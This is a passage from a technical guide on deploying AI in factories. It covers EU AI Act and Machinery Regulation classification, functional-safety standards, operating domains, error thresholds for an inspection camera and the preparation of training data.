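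2. Does it perform a safety function? Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The amended AI Act looks at whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also catches any component whose failure would endanger them, so a supplier can't settle the matter by calling its product a convenience feature. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or performance optimisation is not a safety component.

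3. Does it run critical infrastructure? The AI Act's Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary metalworking factory is outside this list, although the US government would count it as critical manufacturing. At a waterworks, a system that monitors pressure to prevent an accident would be inside it, but one that predicts next month's electricity bill would not.

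4. Does it manage or monitor workers? Annex III also covers AI for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to personal behaviour or traits, and for evaluating workers' performance. Emotion recognition in workplaces is among the banned practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Act does not treat detecting fatigue as recognising an emotion.

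An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

The product laws for pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants, remain in Section A. The AI Act will therefore apply directly to high-risk AI in such equipment from 2 August 2028, although the Commission can waive duties that the product law already covers equally well.

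If all four answers are "no", the AI Act requires little of the plant. The plant must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system, but does not have to guarantee any particular level. Other laws still apply, such as data protection law when a camera records people. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of connected products must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements.

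### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older articles give the date as 14 January because the original text did, but a correction changed it, as IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety compliance, explains. Distributors can go on selling products that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

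The regulation already contains rules for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It lists them in Part A of Annex I, so a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products, must examine them. Part B, which includes protective devices that detect the presence of people, is less strict. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Commission's expert group on machinery, manufacturers can declare conformity themselves for Part B products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

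The regulation sets design rules in addition to the assessment. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For any control system, the regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

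Nobody has settled what "self-evolving" means. Most industrial models learn during development and then run with fixed parameters, so on a plain reading they do not evolve. The testing company Intertek (2025) favours an interpretation in which the system's capabilities also matter, not only when it learns. On that interpretation, freezing the model would not guarantee that it falls outside Part A. Intertek's view isn't official, and the company gains from compulsory testing.

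Machinery makers had the same doubt. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after it finished its official interpretation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in November 2025 that outside assessment was crucial for safe operation. The associations dropped the AI request from their next paper without giving a reason.

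The Commission's guide to the regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, but IBF Solutions reports only draft chapters, dated 18 October. Until the Commission answers the question in the guide, a machine builder with a learned safety function should speak to a notified body early. The builder may end up paying for an assessment it didn't need, but it can't lawfully sell the machine if it skips a required one.

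### The camera and two variants

The inspection camera is part of a machine because it triggers the reject mechanism on the line. It checks quality and doesn't protect people, so it is neither a safety component nor high-risk. The machine's guards must prevent the reject arm from hitting someone, whatever the model's output. No EU law on AI or machinery sets a limit for the two defective parts that get past the camera on an average day. Those are a matter for the customer's contract and, if a part injures someone, for liability law.

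This answer is less certain if the parts are brake discs. The exemption for quality control covers only its non-safety aspects, and a defective disc that passes inspection could kill a driver. A supplier might argue that the camera is a component of the production line, not of the brake, and so cannot be the brake's safety component. The amendment does not resolve this. The law firm Arthur Cox discusses the Commission's draft guidelines on classification in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The supplier should record its reasoning and get legal advice.

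Suppose a second camera stops a robot when someone comes near. This is clearly a safety function. If the camera's model counts as self-evolving, the camera belongs in Part A and a notified body must assess it. Otherwise it is a presence detector in Part B, and the manufacturer may be able to assess it internally. In both cases, if any of the camera's components fails, the robot must stop or be prevented from starting. The manufacturer will also need functional safety standards to show how rarely the camera fails dangerously. The delegated act will add the AI-specific requirements later.

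The third system is software that ranks workers by output. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it first, even though it endangers no one physically. Evaluating workers' performance is an Annex III use, and because the software profiles individuals, its provider can't claim the exception. From 2 December 2027 the provider needs, among other things, risk management, suitable data and technical documentation. The plant must assign competent people to oversee the software, keep its logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. According to IBF Solutions, fines for breaking such duties can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

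| System | Part of a machine? | Safety function? | Result in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection camera | Yes | No, unless perhaps the parts are safety-critical | Ordinary machinery rules; not high-risk |
| Camera that stops a robot | Yes | Yes | Notified body if self-evolving, otherwise possibly self-assessment; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Software that ranks workers | No | No | High-risk under Annex III; duties from 2 December 2027 |

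If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a product type before the high-risk requirements start to apply to that type, that unit and later ones are exempt until the design changes significantly. A plant that buys ranking software in 2028 may therefore get a product that never had to meet these requirements, so it should ask the provider whether the exemption applies.

The inspection camera can also move into the high-risk class without any change to its model. If a manager starts comparing reject rates by workstation to decide who gets a bonus, the plant is using AI output to evaluate people. If this changes the system's intended purpose, the plant can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and access, but under the 2026 amendment it doesn't have to if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk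 system.

### The dispute over machinery

According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disagreements over how to treat regulated products under Annex I delayed the whole amendment.

The legislators gave two main reasons for the changes. First, applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to the same machine might create overlaps, so that the builder of a robot camera would have to satisfy two sets of rules about one risk. Second, the standards meant to explain the AI Act's duties and the national authorities meant to supervise them were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

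*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for ETUC, disputes the first reason, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The amendment supports this argument in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The recital describes how companies can include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and states that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". Late standards are a good reason for a later starting date, but a weak one for moving machinery out of Section A, since makers of pressure equipment face the same shortage of standards and their products stayed in that section.

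The unions mainly object that the move leaves a gap until August 2028. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

Most of the gap comes from the general postponement, not from moving machinery out of Section A. Machinery's high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2028 even if it had stayed there. The move adds to the gap only if the Commission is late. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require records of safety-related decisions, the kind of evidence missing from the forklift story, but this will cover the forklift only if its model counts as self-evolving.

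Ståhl and Romani have a stronger argument about the content of the future rules. The Commission has to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but nobody yet knows how it will translate each requirement, and the amendment provides no substitute if the Commission misses the deadline. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. The unions answer that a standard can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They are right, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet contain the AI requirements that those standards would help to satisfy. A plant that buys a learned safety system before 2028 can close some of the gap by writing the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight into the purchase contract.

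### Harmonised standards and EN 18286

EU product laws state requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. Manufacturers that rely on one are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation, as the Commission put it in a reply to the European Ombudsman. This presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can still challenge a product that turns out to be unsafe. A manufacturer may also prove compliance without the standard, which usually takes more work.

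EN 18286:2026 was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Suppliers could then buy and follow it, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones, in any sector. It corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, lifecycle control and documentation. The supplier of the robot camera could comply fully with EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its training data are suitable or its model accurate enough. Articles 9 to 15 cover those matters, and they are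 the subject of the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*.

Most of the companion standards were unfinished in autumn 2026. CEN and CENELEC say the wider set will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among other areas. The logging standard was still a draft in July, as the "pr" in the title of iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) indicates, and on 11 November IBF Solutions described further harmonised standards as under development.

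A builder of AI safety components can reasonably start with EN 18286 now. Once the delegated act brings quality management into the Machinery Regulation, the standard should be usable there too, because the amendment lets machine makers use AI Act standards until machinery has its own. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity. The supplier of the ordinary inspection camera has no legal need for either standard.

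### Outside the EU

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Federal workplace safety rules require employers to guard dangerous machines, with or without AI. Some states and cities regulate AI in employment, so different rules may apply to the ranking software at two plants of the same company. The United Kingdom has no general AI law either and relies on existing regulators. Great Britain's machinery rules derive from the EU's old directive, so a British manufacturer that exports to the EU must also meet the new regulation. China regulates particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI services, and has mandatory national standards for some machinery. Its data laws can also restrict the export of industrial data, such as images from a Chinese plant that a foreign camera supplier wants to use to retrain its model at home.

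## Setting the scope, the hazards and the measurable requirements

The plant has to set its own limit on how many defective parts the inspection may accept, in terms that a test can check. For example, it can require the camera system to accept at most 2% of defective parts, of three named types, under a stated range of light. A supplier's claim of "technical robustness" is too vague for any test to disprove. To turn that principle into a measurable requirement, the plant has to make several decisions, most of them before anyone collects an image.

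### Intended use and operating domain

The intended use states what the system does, for whom, and what people do with its output. For the camera it could read: "The system accepts or rejects machined steel parts on line 4 by looking for cracks, scratches and missing holes. Inspectors re-check every rejected part. Nobody uses the results to assess workers." The last sentence makes it harder to introduce the bonus scheme described earlier without anyone noticing.

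The operational design domain (ODD) then sets the conditions under which the system is designed to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, and *Defining operational design domain for autonomous systems* (2024) adapts it to other industries with a risk-based method. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a 2025 competition on weld inspection at Renault, gives a real example. Image brightness may range from 60 to 140 lumens, the weld may appear rotated by up to 10° either way, and the part may sit up to 5 millimetres out of position. The model must return "unknown" for any image outside those limits, and an operator then looks at the image.

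Even this domain has gaps. It allows "variable" blur but sets no limit, so it rules out no image for being too blurred. It also uses lumens, which measure the output of a lamp, not the brightness of an image. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, gives the rotation limit for Confiance.ai's weld inspection as 30°, possibly from another version of the project. If a supplier tested to 10° and an installer worked to 30°, the camera could run outside its tested range for months.

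Here is a short domain for the invented camera.

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the line checks it | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part variants | Types A, B and C, at the drawing revisions listed in the contract | Part number from the production order | The whole batch goes to manual inspection |
| Lighting | 800 to 1,200 lux at the part | Light sensor beside the camera | Parts go to manual inspection and maintenance gets an alert |
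| Speed | Belt at up to 0.2 metres per second, parts at least 5 seconds apart | Belt encoder and part sensor | The line slows down, and parts already past the camera go to manual inspection |
| Lens dirt | Contrast on a test plate at least 90% of the clean value | Hourly image of the plate | Someone cleans the lens, and inspectors re-check all parts since the last good image |

Each limit has a reason. At 0.2 metres per second, a part moves 0.2 millimetres during a one-millisecond exposure, which smears any crack narrower than that. The first two rows reflect conditions like those in *Augmenting cobots for sheet-metal SMEs with 3D object recognition and localisation* (2025), where a robot had to recognise 30 part variants in changing daylight. Dirt matters because dust leaves dark spots on the image that software can mistake for edges, as *Outlier Detection Algorithm for Circle Fitting* (2025)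 explains.

People tend to leave out the third column. If nothing on the line measures the light, nobody can tell whether the lighting is within its limit. The last column can add inspection work. If the line runs around the clock, about 417 parts pass between hourly lens checks, and all of them go back to the inspectors if a check fails.

### What could go wrong

Hazard analysis starts from the possible harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, provides the standard vocabulary. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Harm includes injury and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

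A practical way to identify hazards is to ask what happens if each output of the system is wrong, late, missing or stuck. A wrong "accept" is an escape. A late "reject" can be worse, because the arm may remove the next part instead, letting the defective part through and throwing out a good one. If the output sticks on "accept", all 100 defective parts get through each day. A simple counter that raises an alarm after an hour without rejects is enough to catch this last fault. The camera normally rejects about eight parts an hour, so if rejects arrive independently, an hour with none should happen less than once in 3,000 hours.

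The reject arm could also hit someone. For such risks, TR 5469 repeats the usual order of priority: first a safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Ejecting the part with a puff of air instead might remove the hazard altogether. If the plant needs an arm, it needs a guard, which takes priority over a warning sign.

Where the AI itself can cause injury, the analysis should also set the model's error limit. Thales derives that limit from the safety objectives, so that the worst credible error stays below a threshold. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 uses more inputs, which according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) include the safety requirements given to the AI, the definition of its input space, and weaknesses found during operation. Engineers therefore have to revisit the requirements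 when they find new weaknesses in operation.

### How functional safety classifies AI

The next decision is which functions to give to the AI and which to leave to conventional controls. TR 5469 helps by sorting AI along two axes, one of which, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
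|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera that stops a robot when someone comes near |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in a light curtain |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the logic for stopping the robot |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
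| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that slows the robot early, so that the safety scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | The inspection camera, on its own computer, with conventional guards around the arm |

The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient set of methods is known for Class III. One product may contain several classes. The ordinary software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

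At level D, existing risk reduction concepts work for any class, and the model may keep learning in operation. At the other levels, the model must stop learning before release. Class I can then follow existing standards, Class II needs "an appropriate set of requirements", and the report gives no route for Class III.

Most of the work is in deciding which requirements are appropriate. A technical report provides information but doesn't impose requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little. The buyer should ask which level and class the supplier assigned, and why.

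The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply actual requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists these under Part 1, which will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, still described the specification as under development in October. For now, a plant operator can use the drafts to prepare but can't demand a certificate against them.

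### Why engineers keep AI out of the safety function

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the safety integrity levels (SIL) that railways use to limit dangerous failures. SIL 1, the least strict, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours per function, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. They note that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80–99%.

The comparison is rough because accuracy is measured per answer and SIL per hour, but the AI still falls far short after conversion. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and the camera misses 1% of those approaches, there is one dangerous failure every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get under the limit, the camera would have to miss fewer than one approach in a million.

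A camera takes many images of each approach, but the model's misses across them are not independent. If it fails to recognise someone crouching in a grey coat in one image, it will probably fail in every image of that person, so the other images cannot be relied on to catch the miss. Functional safety treats this as a systematic failure, which only a change to the design or process can remove.

The usual calculations don't capture such failures well. Machine builders often use performance levels from a to e, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains for non-specialists. The level depends on the design's redundancy, the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, and resistance to failures with a common cause. These criteria make sense for a relay but are little help in judging whether the training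 images included crouching people. According to TR 5469, some existing safety standards also explicitly forbid AI.

So engineers commonly let a conventional device, such as a laser scanner, stop the robot and give the AI a less critical task. This is usually right, but the scanner stops the robot for a passing trolley as readily as for a person, and each stop loses production. It also reacts only when something has already entered its field. A good model could distinguish the trolley from the person, or detect somebody walking towards the robot and slow it in time.

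Flehmig and colleagues illustrate a compromise with a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and the emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches its flammable limit. The model estimates the size of the leak, then predicts concentrations over the next time steps and indicates how uncertain the predictions are. This gives operators a chance to act before a costly and disruptive shutdown. If the forecast is wrong, a conventional controller still shuts everything down. In tests, the average error of the concentration forecast was a little under twice the sensors' own precision, but the data came from an experimental channel because no open dataset from a ship's tank space exists.

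They place the forecast at usage level D, which seems too generous. A forecast that lets operators act early changes how often the shutdown has to work, and TR 5469 uses a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. At level C, the model is not allowed to learn during operation, and a Class II model must meet extra requirements. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensors in this design, so a sensor that reads low would both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown.

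The case for excluding AI from safety functions may weaken. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI for safety now would have to justify the risk after an accident. He adds that at some point he might instead have to explain why he didn't use AI that would have prevented one.

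### Two escapes and 99 false rejects

The limits for the inspection camera are a business decision. As worked out earlier, on an average day it misses 2 of the 100 defective parts and rejects 99 of the 9,900 good ones. With the 98 defective parts it catches, the reject bin holds 197 parts, just over half of them good.

The camera wrongly rejects only 1% of good parts, but good parts are so common that these rejects slightly outnumber the defective parts it catches. Its overall accuracy is 98.99%, slightly below the 99% that a camera would achieve by accepting every part.

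Re-inspecting the rejected parts also takes time. If an inspector needs two minutes per part, 197 rejects take more than six and a half hours a day. Without re-inspection, the plant scraps the 99 good parts among them.

Most models produce a score for each part, and the plant sets the threshold above which the camera rejects the part. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts. The supplier should provide a table like this one. The strict and lenient rows in this example are invented.

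| Setting | Escapes per day | False rejects per day | All rejects | Share of rejects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 30 | 125 | 24% |
| Current | 2 | 99 | 197 | 50% |
| Strict | 1 | 300 | 399 | 75% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the current one prevents three escapes but adds 69 false rejects, or 23 for each escape prevented. Moving on to strict prevents one more escape and adds another 201 false rejects. The current setting is therefore the best of the three if an escape is between 23 and 201 times as bad as a false reject. Lenient may be better for decorative caps, while even strict is probably too lax for brake discs.

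For the Renault welds, Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a penalty of 3,000 points to a missed defect and 30 to a false reject. The model can also output "unknown", which sends the weld to an inspector and carries a penalty of 41 points if the weld is defective and 20 if it is good. Correct answers also carry penalties, 26.4 points for a correct reject and 0.4 for a correct accept.

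These costs determine when the model should ask for help. If *p* is the probability that a weld is defective, the average costs are:

- accept: 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)
- reject: 26.4*p* + 30(1 − *p*)
- unknown: 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*)

Accepting a weld costs least when *p*, the probability that it is defective, is below about 0.7%. Rejecting it costs least above about 41%, and sending it to the inspector costs least in between. In the competition's dataset, 500 of 22,851 images show defects, or 2.2%. A model that had learned nothing would give every weld that probability, so it should send them all to the inspector. The calculation depends on the model's probabilities being right. If welds that it rates at 0.5% are defective 2% of the time, it will accept welds that it should send to the inspector.

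The threshold should be set by whoever is accountable for the costs of both scrap and missed defects. This is usually the plant manager, advised by the quality manager and bound by the customer's contract. A production manager whose bonus depends on output has reason to prefer a lenient threshold, while the supplier has reason to prefer a strict one because it receives complaints about missed defects but doesn't pay for scrap. Nobody should be able to change the threshold without leaving a record, even on a night shift.

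The contract should also state whether the limit is a rate or a count. If a worn tool raises the defect rate to 5%, the same camera will miss ten defective parts a day while still meeting its 2% limit. If the process improves and only 0.1% of parts are defective, about 91% of the parts it rejects will be good, and inspectors may start accepting rejected parts without checking them.

### A metric, a threshold and an owner

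The other dimensions need the same treatment. Confiance AI's competition measured operational cost, the use of uncertainty, robustness to changes in the image, detection of images outside the domain, and whether explanations saved the operator time. A plant can build a similar list from the expert group's seven requirements. The thresholds below are invented, and a real plant would have to justify each one.

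| Dimension | Requirement that the camera can fail | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inside the domain, it accepts at most 2% of defective parts and rejects at most 1% of good ones | Quality manager |
| Robustness | The escape rate stays below 3% at every corner of the domain, including the dimmest light with the dirtiest permitted lens | Supplier's lead engineer |
| Safe fallback | It marks at least 99% of images from outside the domain as unknown, and at most 2% of those from inside | Controls engineer |
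| Transparency | In nine out of ten correct rejects, an inspector finds the defect in the marked area within ten seconds | Head of inspection |
| Human oversight | Any trained inspector can switch the line to manual inspection within 30 seconds | Production manager |
| Privacy | A monthly sample of 500 stored images shows no people | Data protection officer |
| Environment | After re-inspection, the plant scraps at most five good parts a day | Production manager |
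| Accountability | Staff can find the model version and decision for any serial number within an hour | Quality manager |

The table has no row for fairness because the camera inspects only metal. The plant should record this reason so that someone revisits it if the system's use changes. For the software that ranks workers, fairness would probably come first.

Some requirements prevent the camera from meeting another requirement trivially. A camera that classified every part as unknown would never let a defect escape, so the fallback row caps unknowns at 2% of ordinary parts. Even with this cap, up to 200 ordinary parts a day can go to an inspector.

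Each owner needs the authority to block a release. In *Towards a structured AI development lifecycle for reusable AI products*, Celepija, Lepri and Kazhamiakin automate this for public-sector software. They store the thresholds in a configuration file, and a validation step returns true or false before the model can go into service. A factory can do the same for the rows that a computer can check. Many plants, however, don't have enough defective parts to show convincingly in testing that the 2% limit is met.

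A baseline also helps show whether a model is an improvement. ETAIA's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later page on the same weld problem, measures a model's gain in euros over the existing system. A camera that misses 2% of defects is an improvement if human inspectors currently miss 5%, but not if they miss 1%.

### Risks that the principles miss

A list built from general principles will still miss things that depend on the site. The 22 cases that Brintrup and colleagues describe can help fill these gaps. Fourteen concern data, five concern choosing and training the model, two concern verification and one concerns deployment. None falls under scoping because their lifecycle begins with data, but a question at the start could have prevented many of them. The cases are illustrations from practice, so they show how projects go wrong but not how often.

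A company buys cleaning robots for its warehouse from a well-known supplier, which adapts what robots have learned at other sites. The pilot goes well. Then the company changes its cleaning materials, and a robot takes a shortcut through an area where a chemical process is under way and starts a fire. The supplier's principles surely included safety, but the operating domain did not specify the permitted cleaning materials, and no hazard analysis covered what the robot might drive past. A physical barrier around the process would have kept the robot out, whatever it had learned.

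In another case, a camera checks that workers keep their distance and wear protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. To protect privacy, it stores nothing that identifies anyone. The company later combines it with personnel data to estimate who might join a union, then warns those workers away from certain colleagues or moves them to other shifts. The original camera could have met every privacy requirement when tested. Protecting workers from such reuse requires a stated purpose, an explicit list of excluded uses, and an owner whom management can't easily overrule.

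Other cases turn on a single question about the site:

| Case | What went wrong or could go wrong | Question for scoping |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery forecasts | Few people work in the warehouse on Fridays, so staff log Friday's deliveries on Monday and punctual suppliers look three days late | What event does the timestamp record? |
| Powder metallurgy | The company samples five parts from each batch of 1,000 at every step, but different ones each time, so it can't link process settings to quality | Can the plant follow one part through the whole process? |
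| Food allergens | A supplier leaves an allergen out of its data, and the manufacturer's label omits it too | Whose mistake could hurt someone, and who checks for it? |
| Supply chain map | The tool hides a firm's name but shows its location and products, which reveals that a supplier also sells to a competitor | What can users work out by combining the output with what they already know? |

The choice of metric can also depend on the site. In a case about predicting late deliveries, the company can optimise precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, or recall, the share of late orders that it predicts. If precision is low, the company fills its warehouse with unnecessary stock, whereas the factory runs out of parts if recall is low. A supplier could truthfully advertise the inspection camera's recall of 98% or its precision of just under 50%.

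### When nobody does the scoping

If the plant skips these steps, the developers still make the decisions, usually without noticing. The images they have become the operating domain, and whatever the software optimises by default becomes the requirement. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which such an objective goes wrong. It can leave out a constraint, as with the cleaning robot, use a stand-in for the real goal, as when a logging date stands for an arrival date, or fail to account for the conditions of use, as with the energy model and changing production schedules. The paper argues that better optimisation doesn't fix any of these faults, because it still solves the wrong problem. It offers a framework and not a measurement, but the manufacturing cases fit it well.

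A well-defined scope can also drift. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) had seen a system go beyond what its developers had validated. He concluded that the team had bypassed its own assurance process, not that autonomy was a mistake. At the plant, this might begin when someone runs a fourth part type past the camera because the line is free.

Requirements set late are also weak. If a supplier first measures an escape rate of 4% and the plant then discusses what is acceptable, 4% will tend to look reasonable, particularly when the camera is already installed on the line. The people who have to answer for the result may also refuse it. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, quality managers at Renault were reluctant to use the weld inspection system even after engineers had shown that it was feasible.

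## Preparing the data

The operating domain and the error limits determine which data the plant has to collect. If the camera must find cracks in three types of part under light of 800 to 1,200 lux, its developers need images of cracked parts of all three types at both ends of that range. Data preparation has seven steps, and each should leave evidence that an outsider can inspect.

| Step | Main dimension | Evidence |
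|---|---|---|
| Planning collection | Robustness | A list of conditions to cover, with a target number for each |
| Sampling | Robustness, fairness | The sampling rule, with counts by part type, defect and shift |
| Labelling | Accuracy | The labelling guide, agreement figures and a list of disputed parts |
| Cleaning | Accuracy, robustness | A log of removed images, with reasons and counts for each class |
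| Recording provenance | Transparency, accountability | The source, sensor and processing history of every image |
| Splitting | Generalisation | The splitting rule and the groups in each set |
| Freezing a version | Reproducibility, accountability | A version number, a checksum and a named approver |

Privacy matters at every step if people appear in the data.

### The data quality standards

The main international reference is ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 covers concepts and vocabulary, and its European edition is CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025). Part 2, the most useful for an engineer, lists 23 characteristics of data quality, including accuracy, completeness, traceability, balance, diversity and representativeness (ISO/IEC, 2025).

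Representative, balanced and diverse datasets are easy to confuse. For the camera, a representative dataset has roughly the same mix of parts as the production line, a balanced one has similar numbers of good and defective parts, and a diverse one shows many different scratches instead of many pictures of the same scratch. When only 1% of parts are defective, no dataset can be both representative and balanced, so a supplier that promises "high-quality data" should say which it means.

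Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but does not include detailed processes, methods or metrics (ISO/IEC, 2024). Part 4 provides the process framework, and its scope includes labelling training data (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2024). Part 5 is for the people who govern an organisation (ISO/IEC, 2025). In May 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) added a technical report on visualising data quality. The plant still has to choose its own target values, because no general standard can determine how many examples of cracked parts this camera needs.

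Europe is writing two further standards for the AI Act's data requirements, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the drafters hoped to submit both to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. In July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed them as under development, so neither can yet give a presumption of conformity.

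The convenor of the responsible working group outlined a June 2025 draft of the dataset standard. Davenport writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the draft treats raw data and annotations separately, then covers the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets and the independence of test data. A supplier can already organise its records this way.

### Planning and sampling

Xiao and colleagues argue that later work on the model cannot fully recover what the sensors failed to capture. If one pixel covers 0.2 millimetres of the part, a crack 0.05 millimetres wide fills at most about a quarter of the pixel's width and may disappear in the image noise. The developers should photograph the finest crack that matters before they collect thousands of images.

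Next, the team should work out how long it will take to collect the rare combinations. Suppose 5% of the parts are type C and a tenth of their defects are cracks. Of the 100 defective parts a day, only 0.5 on average will be a cracked type C part, so collecting 30 of them takes two months. The team can photograph each one in dim and bright light, with a clean and a dirty lens, which gives 120 images but only 30 different cracks.

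Older images may help if they can be found. Brintrup and colleagues note that manufacturers often don't know what data they have, because it is spread across emails, control systems and several databases. Different sites may also use different names for the same thing. If line 4 records a "scratch" and line 5 a "surface mark", someone has to decide whether these are the same defect before merging the records.

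The existing inspectors found most of the known defects, so the data carries over any biases they have. If inspectors miss 5% of defective parts, five parts a day enter the data labeled "good", and these are probably the hardest to spot. A camera trained on those labels learns to accept such parts, and a test that uses the same labels counts the mistake as correct. Examining a random sample of accepted parts under a microscope can reveal the problem, but slowly, because 2,000 accepted parts would contain only about one missed defect.

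Developers often train on equal numbers of good and defective parts because the natural mix contains so few defects. The model's scores then overstate the probability of a defect on the real line. If good parts outnumber defective ones there by 99 to 1, a part that the model scores at 50% has only a 1% probability of being defective. Anyone who wants to choose a threshold based on costs, as in the Renault example, has to correct the scores first.

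A representative sample has a weakness too, because common parts dominate the averages. With the same mix, about five of each day's 100 defective parts are type C. If the camera misses one of those five and one of the other 95, it meets its 2% limit exactly, even though it misses a fifth of the defective type C parts. The plant therefore needs enough examples of each type to measure the camera's miss rate for that type, even if type C then makes up a far larger share of the dataset than of production.

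### People in the data

Unlike the inspection camera, the camera that stops the robot needs training images of people. If those images mostly show standing men in orange vests, the camera may be worse at detecting someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or using a wheelchair. The movement monitor described earlier, trained only on men, failed in a similar way, though its mistakes led to unfair reports rather than possible injury.

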